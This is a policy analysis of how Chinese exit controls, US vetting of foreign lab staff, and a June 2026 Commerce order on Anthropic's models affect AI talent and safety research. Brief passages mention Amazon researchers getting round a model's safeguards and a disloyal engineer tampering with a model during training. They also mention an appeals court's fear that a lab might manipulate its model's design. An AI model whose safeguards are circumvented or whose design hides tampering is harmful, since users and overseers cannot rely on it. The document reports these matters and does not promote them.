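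On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas trips by people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials decide who needs approval based partly on how important their work is to the country, not on seniority alone, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. A junior engineer who knows how to train a large model cheaply could therefore need permission even if a senior marketing executive does not.

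China has for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Extending this kind of control to private AI companies was new.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children also need approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, relays that the requirement is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. Officials plan to add more people over time.

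| Date | Step | Where the information comes from | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice against travel to the United States | Wall Street Journal report | No formal ban |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in passports | Press reports | No known confirmation |
| May 2026 | Some private-sector AI staff need approval to go abroad | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg | No known confirmation |
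| 15 September 2026 | Exit and entry regulation takes effect | Published law | Published in full |
| 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg | No public comment from the industry ministry |

The approval rule has been widely covered, but nearly all the articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little confirmation. Reuters said in *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that it could not immediately verify the May report, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Information Age's questions. The reports are still believable because they describe an extension of what China already does with state employees.

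### What the published regulation allows

Premier Li Qiang signed the exit and entry regulation, and Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July. The regulation has only 19 articles, and much of it concerns tourist safety, visa fraud and travel agents.

Article 4 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country on several grounds, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). People who have served detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing can be banned from leaving for six months to three years, as can people who return after committing offences abroad that endanger national security and interests. AI staff are most exposed to the ban for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological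 security. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law firm's guide for multinational companies, notes that this ban has no fixed time limit.

Officials must explain a travel ban in writing and tell the person how to challenge it. They can withhold the explanation if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer could learn of a ban at the airport and never find out why.

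Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far the technology clause goes. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only to people who have broken a rule. They say the regulation doesn't create a new approval system, and nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, thinks the regulation gives Beijing a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording favours Song and Guan on technology, since that clause requires a violation. But the violation can be of unspecified "other regulations", which gives officials wide discretion.

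If Song and Guan are right, the new regulation can't be the legal basis for the reported approvals, which began almost four months before it took effect and cover people who have broken no rule. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the published rules have no separate category for the families of AI specialists. Officials may be relying on China's 2013 exit and entry law, which already allowed some exit bans, or on employers' co-operation.

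An employer that holds its staff's passports may not need a law to stop them leaving the country. Song and Guan distinguish this practice from a formal ban enforced by border officers. They write about public officials, but the distinction should also hold for private labs. A DeepSeek engineer whose employer holds her passport can't travel abroad, even if she is on no border list. She also has no official decision to challenge, which may leave her in a weaker position than someone under a formal ban.

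### Why an exit rule can also discourage returns

The approval rule directly affects people already in China. An engineer in Hangzhou now needs the authorities' permission to fly to California for a job interview. But a Chinese researcher in California also has to consider the rule before accepting a job in Hangzhou.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rates her present job at 100. She gives the Hangzhou job a 70 percent chance of going well, which she would rate at 120. If it went badly and she could return to California after a year, she would rate that outcome at 90. The move is then worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 90 = 111 on average, so she takes the job.

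If she couldn't leave again, she would have to stay even if she disliked the job, an outcome she rates at 40. The move would then be worth 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 = 96, so she would stay in California, even though the job and salary are the same.

Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks officials are to stop her from leaving. With these numbers, she would still take the job unless she put the chance above about 73 percent. A published list of restricted jobs would let most returnees rule out the risk, but the Chinese government has not published one, so researchers whose jobs would not be on it may worry too.

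The new regulation also gives people abroad cause for worry. Human Rights in China, a New York group, notes that embassies and provincial governments judge whether a person's conduct abroad falls under the ban for overseas offences (HRIC, 2026). A Chinese citizen at an American lab might wonder whether a defence contract her employer signed could count against her. There is no sign that officials have used the clause this way. But the ban runs from the date of return, so even visiting her parents at New Year could carry some risk.

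Students could respond by leaving earlier. According to Newtalk's account of a Bloomberg analysis, some engineers may have to decide early in their careers whether to work on sensitive technology in China or build a career abroad. A 22-year-old graduate has no secrets to protect and probably isn't on any list, so the rule may encourage her to leave while she still can. Requiring approval for family members too strengthens that incentive, because a job at a leading lab could later limit where her husband can travel or her children can study.

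### Who has stayed, and who has still returned

The reports do not give the number of refused trips, the number of people on the list, or the name of any AI researcher whom officials turned down under the approval rule. The Next Web suggests that controls could reach several thousand researchers as they spread, but that is a guess. The two Manus founders are the only named AI staff known to have been unable to leave China.

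As the NeurIPS counts showed, most Chinese researchers were staying in China before the approval rule existed. The Next Web also reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. A rule from May 2026 can't have caused changes that were already so large. It may have kept a few valuable people in China who would otherwise have left, but too few to change a national average much.

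The best evidence that the rule has discouraged researchers from returning is a comment by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. He told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys". He was joking about a real incentive, and he gave no examples. Press accounts of the approvals quote analysts more than recruiters or the engineers, who would have good reason to keep quiet.

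Some prominent scientists have continued to return to China, including those Times Higher Education described. But they were academics in many fields, and Chinese academics have faced travel controls for years, so their decisions are a poor test of a rule aimed at private labs. A better test would follow Chinese researchers at American AI companies and compare how many took jobs at Chinese companies before and after May 2026. Authors usually submit NeurIPS papers in spring, so the 2027 conference is probably the first whose counts could show an effect.

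### Pay, shares and research posts

AI researchers also have good reasons to stay in China voluntarily. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is offering its AI team special stock options to keep them from leaving, and that a Chinese robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist. American companies have offered some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so Chinese employers can't outbid them for everyone. But few people receive such offers, and the difference in pay may be small for an ordinary engineer.

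Stock options also keep employees longer than a salary does. An engineer who leaves ByteDance before she has worked long enough to own her options loses money wherever she goes next. The contract gives her a reason to stay, but she agreed to it and can still travel abroad.

Academic posts also attract people, including half of the returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group. A secure professorship with a well-funded laboratory in Beijing may be more attractive than a post at an American university that has just lost its federal grants.

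Damien Ma of Carnegie China told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. He said this earlier in May, before Bloomberg reported the approval rule, so he was not judging its effects. Still, in the example above, the Hangzhou employer could win the researcher back by making the job worth four more points to her in both good and bad outcomes. Money can make up for an exit rule, but Chinese companies must then pay for a government policy. Semafor notes that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep their most prized engineers.

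The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Australia and its partners should not copy China's controls, and should keep researchers through better funding and a sense of public purpose, with targeted security safeguards. This is sensible advice for countries that need to attract foreigners. A government that mainly wants to stop a few hundred of its own citizens from joining a rival might reasonably weigh the drawbacks differently.

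### Know-how that moves only with people

Safety research can suffer even if no one changes jobs. Researchers share much of what they know in papers and code, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which Li of RSIS said stops moving. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

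Testing an AI model involves similar know-how. A hypothetical tester's paper reports that a model broke into a company's network in 40 percent of attempts. The paper may leave out that the model failed almost every time until she gave it a better way to keep notes, or that a faulty scoring program hid its successes for a week. Someone who worked beside her would learn to ask whether a low score was due to the model or the test. A team with only the paper might repeat the test badly and conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

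If engineers from Chinese and American labs stop meeting, each side loses something different. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so testers in London can examine those models without meeting the developers, but they would miss unpublished results and any warnings about how the models behaved in training. Chinese testers usually can't get the weights of the leading American models, or even use the public products, so talking with an American tester may be one of the few ways they can learn how American labs look for dangerous abilities.

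Asia Times (2026) describes the exit and entry regulation as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries under export controls. An engineer who explains why a safety test failed may also reveal how her company trained the model, and border officers can't separate the two. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether oral communications could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. That would matter only for technology on China's control list, but an engineer who isn't sure what the list covers may stick to the published slides even if officials approve her trip.

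Counts of conference authors don't measure this loss, because a DeepSeek researcher who stays in Hangzhou while a co-author presents their paper is still listed as an author. She misses the conversations after the talk, where a stranger might tell her that he tried the same method and it failed.

### Exchanges that continue

Some safety contacts between China and the United States have continued despite the travel controls. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Drawing on a Politico report, Maxwell (2026) adds in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined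 discussions that Concordia hosted.

Concordia's trip shows that people who work on AI safety in Beijing can still reach an American lab. It is weaker evidence about whether engineers at Chinese labs can do the same, because Concordia is not one of the companies whose staff Bloomberg described as needing approval. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng can explain Chinese research and policy, but they can't pass on know-how that DeepSeek's engineers have never shared with them.

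Earlier meetings included more people from the labs. American AI companies, including OpenAI, met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI risks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Leading Chinese figures also attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their presence at such forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though still less important than economic growth.

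This interest produced an institution in February 2025, when leading Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The launch came within weeks of the advice to avoid the United States. Chinese officials were evidently willing to send researchers abroad for an event that served the country's diplomacy while discouraging trips that might reveal company secrets. An approval system lets them make the same choice for each trip, and it probably favours official delegations over engineers invited to small workshops.

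The two governments have also begun to talk more. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had held their first AI dialogue, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. It was the first under the current US administration; officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024. *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive calling communication between the two countries a "starting place". Diplomats can agree on warnings or limits in such talks, but they seldom know how to run a safety test.

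Other forums are becoming more divided. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met G7 leaders in France in June. If Chinese and American researchers increasingly attend separate meetings, they will have fewer chances to compare methods, regardless of the exit rules.

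Ng said the American researchers she met particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia can pass on what it has heard in Beijing, but the companies' founders and senior researchers are the people who could answer for them. Many of them may now need permission to travel to the United States. American researchers could ask them in China instead, but would need a visa and, at some labs, their employer's agreement.

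## Vetting the foreign staff of American AI companies

American officials also worry about know-how leaving the country, and they look first at the foreign researchers at the labs. Vetting means checking whether an employee might pass on secrets, willingly or under pressure, and limiting what that employee can access. The evidence below covers AI company staff in general and does not separate out safety researchers.

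### Theft, spying and the law in China

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while building ties with start-ups in China. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors proved theft in this case, which critics could fairly say they rarely did under the China Initiative.

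Vetting staff does not stop theft by outsiders. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designed its technology.

Foreign governments have also recruited people inside California technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* in an earlier case charged three men with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. Two of them had worked at Twitter, where they looked up Saudi dissidents' account information. One, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen, and a jury convicted him in 2022. The other, a Saudi, flew home before agents could arrest him.

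Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law adds a legal reason for concern, because it requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support and co-operate with the state's intelligence work. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco might ignore a request under the law, but she may find that harder if her parents live in Wuhan. The same pressure would work on a naturalised American with parents there, so citizenship is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable. Beijing is not publicly known to have used the law on an employee of an American lab, though such a case might well stay secret.

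*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that a former FBI agent of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. It also says that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that hostile states might put pressure on employees after they join.

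### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in a meeting room for executives. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

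Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, but they have pointed to his frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and to his family's travel. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Wall Street Journal report, says that he had booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The Saudi government had originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, according to prosecutors, and after a cancellation a member of the Saudi military booked them another flight. The defence says that this man is related by marriage to the defendant's wife and that she left because of a visa problem.

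OpenAI has said it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier refused him bail, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

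The case is therefore weak evidence of state espionage so far. A conviction would show that he made the recording, but not necessarily who he made it for.

### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's staff

The most direct official attack on a lab's foreign employees came out of a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the company refused to drop those limits. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the law he cited defines as a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

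Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, added in a court declaration on 17 March that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many Chinese, and that this increased the risk because they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. The argument was legally useful because the US law at issue is about adversaries. A contract dispute with a Californian company doesn't obviously involve an adversary, but an employee answering to Beijing would.

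Other American labs employ Chinese researchers too. When Meta named 11 recruits to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, according to Metz and Tan. Michael answered that the other labs had given security assurances and behaved in a trustworthy way. So his objection to Anthropic depended on his view of its managers, and he would have considered the same engineer a smaller risk at a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

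Anthropic replied that staff with American security clearances had built the models it supplied for classified work. That is a good answer for those models, though they presumably drew on research by the wider staff, most of whom would have no clearance. The company also gave evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A disloyal engineer would have to tamper with the model during training, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Testers can miss a well-hidden flaw, but that risk applies to any lab's models.

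The Pentagon's earlier conduct also makes the complaint less convincing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and such vetting normally examines foreign influence over a company. In April, a month after Michael's declaration, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a new model built by much the same workforce.

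The courts have split because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the first designation illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left "trust" as the only factor that applied to Anthropic alone. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

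A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear concerns the company's intentions and would apply equally to a lab staffed entirely by Americans.

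Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

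None of this took away any employee's right to work at Anthropic, but it showed other labs that the Pentagon might hold their Chinese staff against them in a dispute. A lab that wants defence contracts now has a reason to hire fewer Chinese staff, and applicants rejected for that reason would have no way of knowing it.

### How a lab checks its people

Companies that make weapons or advanced chips have long had to control what foreign employees see. They write a technology control plan, which sets out who may reach controlled technology and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel, in their Just Security article, want AI labs to adopt such plans and to match the checks to the harm that each employee could do:

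| Employee's access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests for weapons and hacking abilities | A review of travel to, and personal and business ties with, countries of concern |
| Copying model weights or switching off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, checks on finances and foreign influence, and continued monitoring |

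A chip factory can record who opened a secret drawing, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

OpenAI also uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building, according to the Financial Times report.

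Disclosure laws complicate some checks. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a worker's background must tell the worker, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with a candidate. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers a way around this, as it directs security agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting. The agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. An employee who received an unfavorable recommendation would then have few details to dispute.

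### Exclusion, vetting by access, or the same rules for everyone

The simplest policy is to exclude people by nationality. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees from frontier models until the industry objected, and the June 2026 order briefly had that effect for two Anthropic models. Khawam and Schnabel prefer vetting people according to their access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for security measures that apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. One such measure would require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights.

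The known cases are a rough test of the three policies:

| Case | Excluding foreign nationals | Vetting by access | Rules for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Would have kept him out | Possibly, if checks continued after hiring | Possibly, if Google had tracked copied text |
| Recorder at OpenAI, if the charge is true | Would have kept the accused out | Probably not, as a product job might get only basic checks | Room searches could find the device |
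| Abouammo, Twitter | No effect, as he was American | Possibly | Limits on opening users' records would have helped |
| Hack of OpenAI, 2023 | No effect | No effect | Better protection of internal messages might have stopped it |

Exclusion works well in the two cases where the defendant was a foreign national, but it hurts recruitment the most. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would cover fewer people, since the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But Helen Toner, then running the center, told Metz and Tan that people see a crackdown on Chinese talent as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI".

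Exclusion can also backfire if a lab applies it to existing staff, because dismissed engineers take what they know to their next employer.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 300 of them Chinese nationals. Suppose also, to strengthen the case for exclusion, that one in 100 of the Chinese staff would steal the model's weights, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. The lab should then expect 3 thieves among the Chinese staff and 1.7 among the rest. Dismissing all 300 Chinese employees would remove 3 of the 4.7 expected thieves, along with 297 people who would not have stolen anything.

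If the lab instead lets only 50 people copy the weights, chosen in the same proportions as its staff, the expected number of thieves who can reach them falls from 4.7 to about 0.12, and nobody loses a job. Supporters of exclusion could reply that keeping Chinese nationals out of those 50 posts would cut the remaining risk by almost two thirds and affect only seven or eight people. That is a reasonable argument for strict vetting for those posts, but it does little to justify a company-wide ban.

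The example assumes that the limits on access work and that a thief doesn't try to get one of the 50 posts. It also covers only the weights. Rules on copying can't stop an employee from remembering a training method and describing it to someone in China, so a lab has to rely on judging people to prevent this kind of leak.

Vetting foreign staff according to the information they need would hurt recruitment less than excluding them, but the burden would fall mainly on Chinese employees. American export rules let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but make no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. A lab must apply separately for each Chinese employee who needs controlled information and keep that person off the work while the government decides, whereas a Canadian colleague might be able to start the same task immediately.

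Rules that apply to everyone would slow all 2,000 employees a little without singling anyone out. This is probably the easiest policy to explain to a Chinese candidate choosing between an American lab and one at home. But it can't fully replace vetting under current law, because the deemed export rule would still apply. The best combination is probably Brundage's approach for the whole company, plus Khawam and Schnabel's stricter checks for the few people who can move weights or draw out weapons information.

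### Has anyone left because of it?

The best-known departure involving suspicion of China is that of Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google in 2025. In a blog post, he said he left partly because Anthropic had publicly described China as a serious security threat. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements," he wrote, adding that he thought most people at the company would also disagree.

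Yao was objecting to what his employer's executives had said. No government rule forced him out, and he does not blame a background check in his account. He stayed in the United States and joined another American lab, so the country did not lose him. Still, his case is evidence that a company's tone can drive a researcher away, and government officials who describe Chinese staff as a danger might have a similar effect.

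Yao seems to be the only publicly known researcher who left an American lab because of vetting, and nobody seems to have counted such departures. Sheehan and Zhuang's count suggests that general suspicion had not driven many Chinese researchers out by 2025. But their count ended before Michael's declaration and the arrest at OpenAI, and it included many professors, who face fewer checks than lab staff.

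Employees whose visas depend on their jobs may also put up with vetting. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers already avoid travelling abroad for fear that officials won't let them back in. A Chinese engineer might stay for years while advising younger friends from her old university not to apply.

The labs have better information than any outside researcher. They know how many Chinese candidates turned down offers each year, how many withdrew after receiving the security questionnaire, and how long employees waited for licences. Comparing those numbers before and after a lab tightened its checks, and against the numbers for other foreign candidates, would do much to show how far the checks deter or delay Chinese researchers. No lab is known to have published these numbers.

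## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. Under vetting, Anthropic would have decided which of its staff could use them. Reports of what followed describe the company's roughly 3,000 staff as a whole. Anthropic has not published how many of them are foreign nationals, or how many of those foreign nationals work on safety.

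### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. People close to the matter told the Financial Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*) that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch.

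The department reversed itself three days after the release. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials on Friday 12 June. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 that afternoon. He cited a rule about technology that might reach hostile military intelligence services, and required a licence before the company gave either model to a foreign person or sent it to another country. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had 90 minutes to comply, and that evening it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

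The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a minor flaw that other companies' models shared. Neither Sacks nor Anthropic said a foreign employee of the company had done anything wrong. The dispute was about safeguards and customers, and the foreign staff lost access because of the legal tool Lutnick chose.

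Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also lifted the licence requirement for those institutions' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

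| Group | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's American staff and permanent residents in the United States | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 | No licence needed |
| Approved American institutions | Both models switched off | Mythos 5 allowed | Both models allowed |
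| Other customers | Both models switched off | Both models switched off | Fable 5 from 1 July |

The withdrawal had conditions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

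### How the letter worked in law

Officials usually publish a list of technologies that need an export licence, and companies check their products against it before selling them abroad. Changing the list can take months because the department normally asks for public comment first.

An "is-informed" letter avoids the delay because it takes effect at once. Officials use it to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before publishing a wider rule. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

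Under the deemed export rule, the letter also applied to foreign nationals working in Anthropic's US offices. Showing controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada, and normally requires a licence only if sending the technology to Canada would. Lutnick required a licence for every destination, so Anthropic needed one for a Canadian engineer as well as for a Chinese one.

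The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, so it is hard to see how it justifies requiring a licence for a Canadian.

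It is also unclear whether using a model counts as receiving it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring such remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export either, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

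The government's best reply is that access to a model leaks the technology even if the user never sees the weights, because a foreign lab can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this.

Most of these objections are stronger for customers than for employees. Customers receive only answers from Fable 5, but some Anthropic engineers work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit export law more cleanly than any other part of a model, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay also considers access to them probably a release of technology. A judge could therefore have restored customers' access while leaving some researchers shut out. The ban on those researchers was still open to challenge, because American law defines technology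 as information needed to make or use some other controlled item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick named no such item.

Legion, which makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any judge had ruled on it, which left little for the court to block. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department could presumably issue an order to another lab in the same way.

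### Who counted as a foreign person

Most news reports and Anthropic's statement said that the order covered "foreign nationals", which would ordinarily include people with green cards. Lutnick's letter used the narrower legal term "foreign person". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents, naturalized citizens or people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore keep using Mythos 5 in San Francisco, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

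Although Lutnick named no country, the order probably affected Indian and Chinese employees most, because they face the longest waits for green cards. A French engineer who joined Anthropic several years ago is more likely to have had a green card by June 2026 than an Indian engineer who joined on the same day.

The licence requirement covered every destination as well as every foreign person, so even an American in a London office probably needed a licence. The German broadcaster DW, citing The New York Times, reported that the order could stop Anthropic's employees in allied countries such as Canada and Britain from using the models.

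### Why Anthropic switched off both models

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It might know a customer's email address and payment details, but a French student in Boston can have an American bank card. Business customers are harder to check because their requests may come from company software connected to Fable 5 rather than from a named employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that the rule could apply to foreign employees who used the models indirectly through such software.

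To shut out only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship or residence from its customers within 90 minutes, and any mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting down access for everyone may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to their own government, but the deadline is enough to explain it.

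Anthropic could identify foreign nationals much more easily among its staff than among its customers. American employers must check that each person they hire may work in the country, so the company had records that would identify most of its foreign staff. Customers of every nationality lost access to the models, but employees who were citizens or green card holders could keep using them.

### Research inside Anthropic

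Safety work at Anthropic continued during the 18 days. Its researchers checked Amazon's findings against eight other models and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic's researchers could hardly have done their work without running Fable 5, so some of them must have kept access. They were most likely Americans and permanent residents, since Anthropic has not announced a licence for any individual employee.

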